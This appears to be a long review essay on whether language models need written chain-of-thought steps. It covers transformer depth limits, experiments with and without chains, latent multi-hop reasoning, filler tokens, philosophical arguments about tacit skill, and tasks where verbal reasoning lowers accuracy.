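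Lower bounds are hard to prove because the proof has to rule out every possible method. Fortnow notes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to show, among other things, that every possible set of neural network weights fails on some problem. Widely believed conjectures can also turn out to be false. Aaronson mentions in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that no algorithm can solve a certain basic logic problem in much less than exponential time. Theorists had based many other results on it.

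There is a way around the assumption for real models, because they store each number with a fixed number of bits, however long the input is. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer with fixed precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot take a majority vote over inputs of every length, so they cannot solve the five-cup problem either, because solving it would let them compute majority. This version of the limit is proved, but it describes real models only roughly, since they have a maximum input length and the theorems concern inputs that grow without end.

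### Which tasks gain from written steps

People discovered that written steps help before anyone had a theory of why. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed language models a few problems with worked solutions, followed by a new problem to solve. With eight such examples, the largest version of Google's PaLM model solved about 57% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. When the examples gave only the answers, it solved about 18%. Putting the reasoning after the answer in the examples brought almost no improvement, as one would expect if the model has to read the steps to use them.

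Sprague and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, asked how far this benefit extends. They combined published results with their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, comparing written reasoning with direct answers. Written reasoning helped substantially on mathematics and logic and much less elsewhere. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, the two methods were almost equally accurate unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

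Much of the gain came from carrying out symbolic operations, such as working through a calculation. Models did better still when they handed these operations to a symbolic solver, a conventional program designed to perform them. This fits the idea that written steps act as working memory for a system that has little of its own.

But the pattern does not match the theorems exactly. An equals sign indicates that a problem involves symbols, not that it needs a long series of dependent steps, and multiplication, for instance, is within TC⁰. Training could also explain part of the pattern, because mathematical text is full of worked solutions, while people seldom write out how they recognised an awkward sentence. The study also predates most reasoning models, which produce much longer chains.

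### The same model with and without its chain

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested a problem closely related to the cup problem, using the sixty rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Small transformers read a sequence of these rearrangements and had to give their combined effect. Those trained to write the running result after each item were always right, on sequences of up to 128 items. When the researchers replaced the completed chain of results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, compared with 1.7% for guessing.

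They also trained networks to answer without a chain, giving them the correct running result at every position during training. Networks with two layers kept track of about 8 rearrangements, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. This is the limit that the theory describes, but it is not very tight. Twenty swaps make only ten of these rearrangements, so a four-layer network trained for the purpose should manage the cups example in a single pass.

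Other failures in the same experiments have more to do with training than with depth. Networks that wrote at most every second running result stayed at chance. The theorems don't require this, since the number of steps still grows in proportion to the input when halved, and four layers can easily combine two or three rearrangements. On a different set of sixty operations, for which a shallow circuit exists, networks without a chain learned only part of the solution and reached 25%.

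General-purpose models showed a wider gap between what a forward pass could do and what it does. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights the same problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object. With its full chain of thought, the largest model was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. With no chain of thought, or with filler instead, no model exceeded 3%, even after four rotations. They present this as the return to guessing that their theory predicts. But the models did equally badly on two sets of rotations that a shallow circuit can handle, and four steps are few, so lack of depth is unlikely to be the main reason they failed.

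He and colleagues then turned to competition mathematics, where nobody knows how much of the work has to be serial. They let Qwen3-32B and three smaller reasoning models finish their chains, replaced the chains with filler and made the models answer immediately. On the MATH-500 problem set, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. On two years of the harder AIME, an American high-school competition, Qwen3-32B lost 82 and 69 points. The models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500 without their chains, and the largest did best. The loss was about the same across model sizes, so larger models solved more problems in a single pass but depended no less on their chains for the rest.

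These large differences probably overstate how much the models need to write. The models had been trained to reason at length and presumably had little practice answering immediately. The procedure also erased text that often contained the answer. When the researchers kept the first half of Qwen3-32B's chains on the 2024 AIME, the model got 33% right, and in 38% of cases the answer already appeared in that half. A chain can help because the model works out the answer in it or because it contains an answer the model had already reached, and erasing the chain doesn't show which.

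### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that there is a limit on serial problems as they get longer, but not where it lies for a particular model or how many everyday tasks come near it. A model with several dozen layers can do many rounds of combining, and most questions people ask involve far fewer dependent steps than a thousand swaps. The small networks show that single-pass ability can grow quickly with depth, but the Qwen3 results show that a trained model may use little of its capacity.

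The theorems also don't cover work that a model can do in parallel. Much of what Dreyfus and Polanyi called skill seems to be of this kind. To recognise a friend's face, or to sense that a king's side is weak in chess, a person has to weigh many features together, which may not require a long series of steps. A forward pass does many computations in parallel and few in sequence, which plausibly suits such judgements. Someone could accept every theorem here and still agree with Cheng that no usable set of rules describes what happens in one pass.

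He and colleagues stress that their results do not depend on the chain being faithful or human-readable. The tokens only have to carry information from one pass to the next, so a private code would work as well as English. Long serial problems require a loop, and written tokens provide the only one in the standard design, but other designs may not need text. A person watching the cups follows the ball silently because their memory changes with every swap. Similarly, a transformer that fed its own activations back in as many times as the length of the problem required could escape the limit. He and colleagues' limit covers such systems only if the number of repetitions stays fixed as the input grows.

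Finally, a forward pass produces each token in the chain. This hardly matters with the cups, because a simple rule determines each new position. In a proof, many next lines would be valid but few would help complete it, so the model has to choose well. It can deliberate in writing about which line to try, but it also has to choose the words of that deliberation. Ryle used a similar regress against the idea that intelligent action always comes from consulting instructions first, since a person can also consult instructions stupidly. A model may therefore need written steps to carry out long reasoning, but it cannot rely on them for the judgement that goes into each step.

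## The view that text cannot carry skill

Some critics deny that training on text can produce skill. Philosophers who follow Dreyfus argue that skill requires having a body, being involved in a situation and having something to lose in it. Sociologists of science argue that experts pass on their judgement mainly in conversation, so much of it is never written down. These arguments are independent, because a robot might meet the philosophers' conditions without learning from experts' conversations, and a model trained on transcripts of those conversations would still lack a body.

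### A body, a situation and something at stake

Dreyfus took much of his account of skill from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. A carpenter at work usually just uses the hammer, and notices it as an object with a certain weight and length mainly when it breaks. Heidegger called the hammer ready-to-hand when it is simply being used and present-at-hand when it is noticed as an object. He also thought people can be absorbed in their work because things matter to them, a condition he called Care. He traced Care to mortality, since people with limited time have to choose what to do with it.

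*The Metaphysics We Train* (Shakeri, 2026) applies these ideas to neural networks. Dreyfus had doubted that a program could pick out what is relevant in a situation without an endless supply of rules. Shakeri grants that the attention operation in transformers appears to have solved this problem, but argues that a transformer only ever treats words as present-at-hand, as objects with measurable properties to compare. On this reading, a transformer calculates relevance without anything being relevant to it.

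Shakeri thinks this helps to explain why some systems fail. A program that allocates medical treatment to reduce costs may deny it to the most expensive patients. Engineers would say that somebody chose the wrong objective. Shakeri agrees, but adds that a system without Care cannot ask whether it should be minimising costs at all. A manager might carry out the same policy, but could at least feel that something was wrong.

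This example suits a narrow program better than a language model. A language model given the hospital's plan can write that the plan would harm the sickest patients and suggest a different goal, because people have written many such objections. Shakeri could reply that the harm still doesn't matter to the model. That may be true, but the model would have raised the right objection without Care, so the absence of Care would not explain a failure.

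Shakeri argues that reinforcement learning does not give a model a stake, even though training rewards some attempts and not others, because the reward is only a number. When an attempt ends the system starts another, so it has in effect infinitely many lives, whereas people fear a cliff because the fall could kill them. Shakeri calls the difference "ontological", meaning that it concerns what kind of thing the system is, and says that better algorithms will not remove it. No level of performance could therefore count against the claim, and the claim gives no reason to expect a model to do any particular task badly.

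### Feedback without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, try to separate what a body provides from the body itself. They define grounding as a consistent connection between symbols and something outside the symbols, and an intelligent system as one that has motivation, can predict, understands cause and effect, and can learn from experience. They argue that prediction doesn't need grounding but the other three do, and that a digital environment can provide that grounding as long as it responds consistently to what the system does.

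For example, a model that writes a program can run it and get an error if the code divides by zero, however plausible it looked. The model can then revise the program and run it again. Developers also use the outcomes of such attempts in reinforcement learning. A model trained this way still reads and writes only text, but it has learned from more than other people's descriptions, because whether a program runs does not depend on what anyone has written about it.

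The argument relies on a definition of intelligence that leaves out the body. Ma and Narayanan concede that physical intuition may require a body, but reply that intelligence does not require physical intuition. Dreyfus would hardly have accepted that. The question of skill, though, can be considered one skill at a time. A model can get the kind of feedback it needs to improve at repairing programs by repairing them, but this gives it no practice at riding a bicycle.

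### What a record of expert play preserves

Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, find a gap in Dreyfus's argument. Dreyfus thought a chess program would have to search through possible moves, find a mathematical shortcut, or use rules of thumb supplied by experts. There are far too many possible games to search them all, and rules of thumb have exceptions that experts recognise but cannot list.

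Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also stored 700,000 games by grandmasters. When a position had occurred in those games, the program checked which moves the grandmasters had made, how often, how strong the players were and how the games had ended. It gave a bonus to moves with a good record, and sometimes played one without searching ahead at all. Using records of what experts had done avoided the problem that they could not fully say what they knew.

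Martin and Williams see language models as a later version of the same technique. They describe ChatGPT as one component of an "extended-mind cyborg", whose human members produce the training text and write the prompts. They do not conclude that ChatGPT is skilled on its own.

Chess is unusually well suited to written records, because a list of moves includes everything that matters to the result, whereas a recipe leaves out most of what a cook does. Even in chess, a stored game helps only when the same position comes up again, so Deep Blue still needed its search for all other positions. A language model can respond to sentences that appear nowhere in its training text, which requires it to have learned something more general than a list of stored examples.

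### Judgement that experts learn in conversation

The sociologist Harry Collins has spent about 45 years among physicists who look for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space and time. In a 2014 study, he sent some of them a paper by a university physics professor which argued that laser detectors like theirs could not detect these waves. One physicist called the paper professionally done, with clear figures and equations that were mostly explained, but they all declined to study it further.

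Collins and Thorne (2026) list eight reasons in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. The physicists had never heard of the journal or the author, who had little record of scientific achievement. They had not seen similar articles by him. The journal and the paper seemed to draw on the same small circle of authors and citations. The style was wrong, and the paper resembled other attacks on relativity, which physicists had stopped taking seriously. Collins added that the physicists' training had directed their attention elsewhere.

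Collins and Thorne argue that such judgements are almost entirely tacit. Physicists acquire them by talking in small groups whose members trust each other, and language models are not present. This matters most at the frontier of a science, where people discuss ideas before they write about them. When researchers first built a type of carbon dioxide laser, for example, many worked from circuit diagrams and put a heavy capacitor on the bench. Their lasers failed because the wire from the capacitor was too long. People who had spent time with a successful group copied how it mounted the capacitor upside down above the laser, which kept the wire short. Many of them did not know why this worked, and the explanation appeared in writing only later.

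The laser case shows that text can leave out something essential, at least for a while. The case of the fringe paper is less clear, because several of the physicists' reasons leave traces in print. Anyone can look up an author's publications or see who cites a journal, and a paper that physicists ignore also goes uncited. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar verdicts from written sources. They object that a statistical test of relevance would reject every radical idea, since new ideas have little written about them. Physicists, however, sometimes consider a wild idea, especially if it comes from a colleague they respect. A model might therefore lack the ability to tell when the usual signs of a bad paper are misleading.

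A follow-up by Collins, Grote and colleagues, *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), does not test this ability directly. They customised two versions of ChatGPT, gave each ten fringe papers on a topic in physics, and told them to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. Two experts scored their answers between 0 and 2 out of 10, and those of the ordinary ChatGPT between 6 and 10. The experiment shows how easily someone can make a fluent model promote bad science, but the instructions ruled out the comparison that might have let the models recognise the papers as fringe.

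Collins and colleagues also asked several models to write up a supposed LIGO discovery of a 1,000-solar-mass black hole merging with a 10-solar-mass neutron star. Neutron stars cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses, and the signal from such a large black hole would be too low in frequency for LIGO to identify. One or two models noticed the first problem and none noticed the second. Missing conversations do not explain the first failure well, because the mass limit is in textbooks. The models may have just written the paper because the prompt asked them to.

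### A puzzle with goats

More broadly, Collins and Thorne argue that many of the apparent improvements in models come from people writing down solutions that the models then absorb. Their example is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds.

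In April 2025 Collins and Thorne gave 20 models a version of the Monty Hall problem set after an apocalypse. All 20 recommended switching. They also put the question to people, and excluded two replies that gave no explanation and two that disputed the original solution. The remaining ten people all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, in which case it is better to stay with the first box. The difference is striking, even though many of the models were versions from the same few companies and so were not 20 independent attempts.

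Collins and Thorne expected models to get the puzzle right within a year or two, once people had discussed it online. Later success on this puzzle therefore cannot test their theory, because the theory predicts it too. New puzzles are more informative, and Collins had already tried one. In 2023 ChatGPT had failed a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass, so that the contestant could see the car. After it learned to handle that version, Collins made the doors opaque again and had the goats defecate on their way in. ChatGPT answered perfectly, and Collins and Thorne say it is still unclear how. The model probably could not have copied the answer unless someone had already published the same version.

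### Expertise through talk alone

Collins's earlier work offers a reply to the argument from embodiment. In the late 1990s he found that he could discuss technical physics with physicists although he could not do physics. He called this ability interactional expertise. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, explain it by separating language from practice. A community needs people who do the work, or it would have nothing to talk about. But an individual can come to understand the work by talking to them, and can then make technical judgements as good as theirs.

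Collins and Evans offer the deliberately bold conjecture that the best interactional experts would be indistinguishable from practitioners in a test involving only language. Collins passed such a test, in which judges compared his answers with a gravitational-wave physicist's. The rules excluded mathematical questions, and the organisers edited out obvious signs of style. Collins and Evans also expected blind people to fail when posing as sighted people, and were surprised that they did not.

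Collins and Evans's philosophical example is Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat used her case to argue, against Dreyfus, that someone can learn a language without the usual bodily experience. Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger replied that Madeleine still had a body, with a front and a back. Collins and Evans admit that Sacks's account is not a reliable test, because he wrote it for another purpose.

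Conversation can give someone interactional expertise in cycling, so that they understand it, but it can't teach them to ride. Collins agreed with Lenat about bodies, but he still held that computers could not be intelligent because they could not be socialised, that is, brought up in a community's way of speaking and acting. He thought that talk carries tacit knowledge of its own, which goes well beyond words and grammar.

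That position is now harder to defend in principle. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages between colleagues who know each other as a continuation of conversation, so writing itself is not the obstacle. They also say that a model placed among physicists might pick up understanding from their speech much as Collins did, though, like him, it would lack a general training in physics. The remaining objection is that models lack access to the right conversations in the right order, and developers could in principle change that.

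### Recovering what experts leave unsaid

A model might also be able to work out what experts know from what they do, without hearing them discuss it. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this on tutors who teach mathematics to young children. They used an existing collection of written tutoring conversations, each ending with a pupil's mistake, along with a novice's reply and an expert's reply to each mistake. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step method.

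Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of steps. They compared these steps with the method from the interviews. GPT-4o used each set of steps to respond to new mistakes in one experiment, and people who had never tutored mathematics did so in the other. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10.

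| Guidance given to the novices | How far they scored below the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Experts' own stated method | 0.43 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing conversations | 0.48 |
| Steps GPT-4o extracted from conversations | −0.09 |

With the extracted steps, the novices scored about as well as the experts. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, the extracted steps also beat the experts' stated method by about a quarter of a point. Cho and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated this first experiment with two newer Claude models, but a weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, extracted no steps that helped.

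So what experts wrote can contain useful know-how that their own explanations leave out, but the know-how here was fairly simple. Novices who had the extracted steps outscored those using the experts' method because GPT-4o rated their replies as more caring, and there was no clear difference in usefulness. Two of the steps were to acknowledge the pupil's effort and to end with encouragement, and about 60% of these novices' replies began with something like "Good try". When GPT-4o wrote the replies, general advice from a tutor-training website scored about as well overall as the extracted steps, but it was less useful for correcting the mathematics.

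The scores are reasonably credible. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of 40 replies, and their overall ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.71), though less well on usefulness (0.54). But the experts may not have followed the steps that improved the replies, just as a rule about adjectives can fit the speech of someone who does not use it. The task also involved only writing, so the study provides little evidence about skills that text records only in part.

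### Which claims evidence can decide

The claim that bodies matter can be tested if it predicts particular mistakes. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, attributes models' errors in basic physical reasoning to their lack of contact with the physical world, but notes that research on such errors is still sparse. If that is the cause, models trained only on text should keep making these errors even as they improve at other things, and models that also learn from robots or simulations should make fewer. If text-only models stop making them, that kind of physical reasoning did not require a body.

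The claim about conversation can also be tested. Researchers could give a model a mix of new papers, including fringe work and a few odd ideas that physicists decided to take seriously, and compare its choices of which to take seriously with the physicists' choices. They could then add transcripts of the physicists' discussions to the model's training data and repeat the test. If Collins and Thorne are right, the transcripts should help most with the odd ideas that physicists took seriously. Another test would be Collins's own imitation game, with a model in his place.

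No experiment of this kind could settle whether a model that passed had skill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute over a similar question. Yildirim and Paul credited models with instrumental knowledge, and Goddu and colleagues replied that models "don't know anything" in the human sense. The two sides could agree about every answer a model gives and still disagree about whether it knows anything. Budding uses Davies's definition of tacit knowledge, which requires a certain causal structure inside the model but not a body or anything at stake. Researchers can look for this kind of knowledge in the model's activations, but Shakeri's account would give them nothing to look for.

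## How much models can do without writing steps

If a model's competence depends on the steps it writes, it should do badly when it has to answer immediately. In tests by He and colleagues, models often did badly on competition problems when they had to answer this way, but nobody could list the steps those problems required. Other researchers use questions that link a few simple facts, so it is clear what the model has to work out silently.

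### A question about Tesla

Researchers call "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" a two-hop question because answering it takes two facts: the inventor Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model that can write out its steps would write "86" and then name the element. If the answer has to come first, the model must retrieve Tesla's age and use it to retrieve the element before it writes anything.

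A model can store both facts and still fail to combine them, because it has to retrieve the age early enough for later layers to look up the element. If the layers that could supply "radon" come before the ones that supply "86", the model can't use them to look up the element unless it first writes "86" down.

A right answer does not prove that the model took both steps, since it may have seen the question in training or guessed correctly. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year the actress Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the Games were in Los Angeles. But a model could answer "United States" without working out the year, either because those words often appear near her name or because they are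 a common answer to questions about countries.

### Ruling out the shortcuts

To rule out the first shortcut, Yang and colleagues searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only the 7,232 questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same document. To rule out the second, they removed the subject from each question and discarded any that a model still answered correctly. They then scored each model only on questions where it knew both separate facts.

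The two best of the 41 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, got 8.4% and 7.6% of these questions right. When it wrote out its steps, GPT-4o got 92.8% right. On a similar set of questions without these precautions, the models' average score was about three times as high, so earlier tests probably overestimated what models could do without writing steps.

Both models were right more than 80% of the time when the linking fact was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is, but only about 6% of the time when it was a year. The low overall scores mostly reflect the year questions, which make up about 96% of the total. Yang and colleagues suggest that facts about the same country appear together in training data more often than facts about the same year. A model may also represent a university's country almost as soon as it processes the name, which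 would leave only one fact to look up.

Outsiders usually cannot check what a model was trained on, but the developers of OLMo 7B, a small model, published its training text. Yang and colleagues found 110 questions that required combining two facts, both of which OLMo learned at some point. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some stage, although the subject and answer had never appeared together in its training text. In 12 of the 13 cases, it learned the two facts before it could answer the question that combined them.

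### Teaching a model new facts

Another way to rule out memorised answers is to make up the facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained four models on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models had learned the separate facts and usually answered correctly if they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though their training had included hundreds of other two-hop questions answered the same way.

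Layer order does not seem to be the whole explanation. If models stored facts in random layers, about half of the pairs should have been in a usable order. Balesni and colleagues also trained one model, Llama 3 8B, to store the first fact of each pair in lower layers than the second, but this did not help either.

The results were different when the model already knew one of the facts. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of made-up facts, the model answered about 20% of such questions correctly without writing any steps. It knew the real-world fact only about 65% of the time, so it was unlikely to score much above 65%. No document could have linked a fictional woman to the creator of Scala, so this is the clearest evidence from 2024 that a model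 can combine two facts without writing out the steps.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the failures occur because the model learns "Hay" separately as the output that follows a question about Russ and as the input to a question about a birthplace. The internal form that suits one role may not suit the other. Writing the word out would turn the output into an input. This doesn't explain why a model can combine two facts silently when only one of them is familiar, which the researchers also found surprising.

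### Arithmetic in the wrong order

Arithmetic with random numbers also makes it hard to rely on memorised answers. Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, gave the model Qwen2.5-72B problems such as E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5, A = B − 1, and asked it to give the value of A (here, 9) immediately. It got 65% of these five-line problems right, whereas guessing would have given about 5%. With the same lines in reverse order, it got 15%. Models that could write out their steps were right nearly every time in either order.

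Yu also looked for the intermediate values in the model's activations and found little trace of them. Yu concluded that the model was relying on experience rather than calculating step by step, but examined only the activations at the last token of the problem. When the lines are in order, a model can work out each letter's value as it reads that line and store the result in the activations there for later positions to use. In reverse order, it cannot work out any value until it reaches the last line. If a model does this, the drop in accuracy reflects how it organises its steps rather than an absence of steps.

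### Newer models and longer chains

By about the end of 2025, the best models could answer many two-hop questions and some three-hop ones. The scores below are for questions that link largely unrelated facts, such as people's ages at death, atomic numbers, Nobel Prize winners and the order in which US states joined the union. A model that always gave the most common answer would score less than 5%.

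| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's scores are for a prompt that included the numbers 1 to 300 between the question and the answer. Without those numbers, it got 46% and 18%. Gemini's results are somewhat uncertain because users cannot switch off its reasoning. The tester had to write the start of its reply and mark any answer that came with reasoning as wrong, so a little hidden reasoning may have gone undetected.

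The main difficulty seems to be using one remembered fact to retrieve another. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on questions that require this. But when the prompt included tables of the facts and repeated the problem several times, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than three quarters of the four-hop ones.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains from memory. One question starts from the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name. The model has to count the letters in his surname and then name the element with that atomic number. Replacing "Belgrade" with "the capital farthest down the Danube" adds a step, as does replacing "the Danube" with "the longest river through Ulm", or "Ulm" with "Einstein's birthplace".

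| Where the question starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

These figures come from an informal test in which one person wrote 24 questions and asked each model every question 20 to 50 times. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. The questions were new, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised them. Guessing is a bigger concern. Most surnames have four to nine letters, which leaves only about six likely elements, so guessing could explain the 20% in the last row.

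*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a broader test from September 2026, with 37 sets of tasks. Astra did at least as well as the earlier GPT-5.5 on 33 of them. It got 77% of competition mathematics questions right, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, and 78% of chess puzzles, compared with 34%. It made no mistakes on chained lookups with up to ten links. But it got only 31% of sudoku questions right, 24% of crossword questions and 15% of questions about KenKen, a number puzzle similar to sudoku. People often solve such puzzles by trying a possibility and going back if it fails, which may be particularly hard to do without writing.

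The same analysis estimates that, without writing steps, Astra can answer about half of the questions that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. For GPT-5.5, the figure is about 3 minutes. The estimate for Astra is very rough. Many of the tasks were too easy to reveal Astra's limit, so the analysts added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assumed that it would fail them all. Without those, the figure was two and a half hours. It ranged from about 15 seconds to more than two hours for individual sets of tasks, so a single figure is a poor guide to what Astra can do on any particular task. The analysts also gave Astra only one attempt at each question and used a different prompt than for earlier models.

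Astra's design may explain part of the improvement. It is reportedly a looped transformer, which sends activations through some layers more than once. A loop would let the model use a fact stored in early layers even if it only identified which fact was needed in later ones. However, the number of operations Astra can perform in sequence is apparently within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence rather than to the loop.

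### Meaningless tokens before the answer

Counting to 300 can help a model answer a question about Nobel Prize winners, even though the numbers are the same for every question and so contain no information about the answer. Researchers call such text filler tokens. Filler tokens add positions at which the model can compute in parallel, and later layers can use the results. Unlike written steps, filler tokens cannot carry a result from the last layer back to the first.

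Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models with filler in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. The arithmetic problems had five to seven nested operations, and the multiplication problems used four-digit numbers. In the main comparison, each prompt included ten solved examples, and the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100.

| Model | Arithmetic: without and with filler | Multiplication: without and with filler |
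|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8%, 57.0% | 71.8%, 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0%, 61.7% | 96.0%, 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5%, 32.7% | 70.6%, 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9%, 13.4% | 42.2%, 39.2% |

Baherwani and colleagues report gains of up to 13 percentage points across their experiments, though some models gained nothing on either task. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points in arithmetic, but the researchers could not insert the filler into its reply themselves through its interface. They warn that selection effects may have distorted this result.

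The choice of filler mattered too. The kinds of filler that hurt Qwen3-235B's multiplication most when the prompt had no solved examples helped it most when examples were included. Lists of animals or colours cut another model's accuracy from about 90% to almost zero, because the model produced long outputs instead of short answers. Filler can therefore change how a model approaches a task as well as how much it can compute.

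A gain from filler is not by itself evidence of hidden reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from using any of the text before them, including the question, and Qwen3-235B still gained from the filler on multiplication without solved examples. The model could not have been working on the problem at those positions, so the gain must have had another cause. The researchers suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention, or that moving the answer further from the question may have helped. They tested this on one model and one task, and filler may well provide useful working space elsewhere.

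Astra's results were also mixed. Counting to 500 raised its competition mathematics score by about 12 points, but counting to 10 lowered its score on a numerical strategy task by about 14.

### When writing makes things worse

People can get worse at a task when they put it into words, much as Polanyi said a batsman plays worse when he looks at his bat. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models with and without written reasoning on six tasks where psychologists had found this effect in people. Written reasoning clearly made the models worse at three of them.

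One of these was learning an artificial grammar, a set of hidden rules that generates strings of letters. Models saw 15 valid strings and had to judge whether a new one followed the same rules. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered at once and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Guessing would give 50%. On a subset of the problems, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, got 57.7%, while GPT-4o got 94% answering at once. Those are different models, so the gap may not be entirely due to reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally well with and without reasoning first.

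Liu and colleagues also showed models a photograph of a face and asked them to pick out the same person from five other photographs. As in Polanyi's example of recognising a friend, a description was not enough, because all the faces matched on features such as age, hair and eye colour. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64% to 51% when it wrote out its reasoning. The other five models also did worse, though one of the drops was small enough to be chance.

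The third task was to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o needed about 3 passes through the list to learn the labels when it answered immediately. When it reasoned first, it needed more than 12 and often never learned them all. It kept relying on the feature that was right for only eight of the vehicles.

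Written reasoning did not consistently harm models' performance on the other three tasks. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting logical contradictions from about 53% to 94% on one set of sentences. It made no clear difference to judgements about tilting glasses of water. People seem to make these judgements using a sense of movement that models probably lack. Written reasoning mostly helped models choose the best of four flats from long lists of features, which people have to remember but a model can refer back to.

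The human studies were still a useful guide. Liu and colleagues compared their results with 100,000 random samples of the comparisons that Sprague and colleagues had collected, and no sample showed as large an average loss from written reasoning.

### Whether newer models show the same effect

Later studies have found similar losses on different tasks, but not consistently. Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, compared GPT-4o with o3-mini, a reasoning model, on made-up languages. In a language with a regular plural ending and several exceptions, o3-mini used the regular ending about as often as human adults do, and GPT-4o used it much less. In another language, the models had to judge whether sentences followed a pattern. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the correct sentences, but o3-mini rejected nearly all of them because it was looking for exact matches with sentences it had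 already seen.

Several studies from 2026 compare the same model with and without written reasoning. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests how well models handle individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B, given four examples, was right 95% of the time without written reasoning and 89% with it. Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended reasoning helped with questions about what people mean in social situations, but hurt on some questions about everyday physics and on trick questions about wording. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), models made more mistakes about what other people believe when they reasoned for longer. Limiting the length of the reasoning reduced these mistakes, so long reasoning probably caused some of them, though harder questions may also prompt longer reasoning.

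A model's probabilities for the next token can also contain information that its written answer lacks. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026), GPT-4o had to work out a hidden pattern in a task with 16 possible answers. Its written reasoning led to the right answer 9% of the time, close to chance, while its next-token probabilities favoured the right answer 21% of the time. This evidence is weak because it comes from a small sample with a single prompt.

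Writing out reasoning can reduce a model's social stereotypes without reducing its other automatic associations. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) asked models to match, for example, words about careers or families with men's or women's names. On a scale where 1 is completely stereotyped and 0 is unbiased, reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score from 0.59 to 0.18, but made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Reasoning produced no such reduction for words like "cause", which are neutral in meaning but often appear near words for bad things. The effect on stereotypes may therefore come from what developers have trained models to avoid, rather than from writing disrupting automatic associations in general.

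### Silent steps and skill

Models can now do more without writing steps than they used to, which counts against the idea that they need written steps for every problem with more than one step. This improvement doesn't remove the limit on very long serial problems, since ten lookups are far fewer than a thousand cup swaps.

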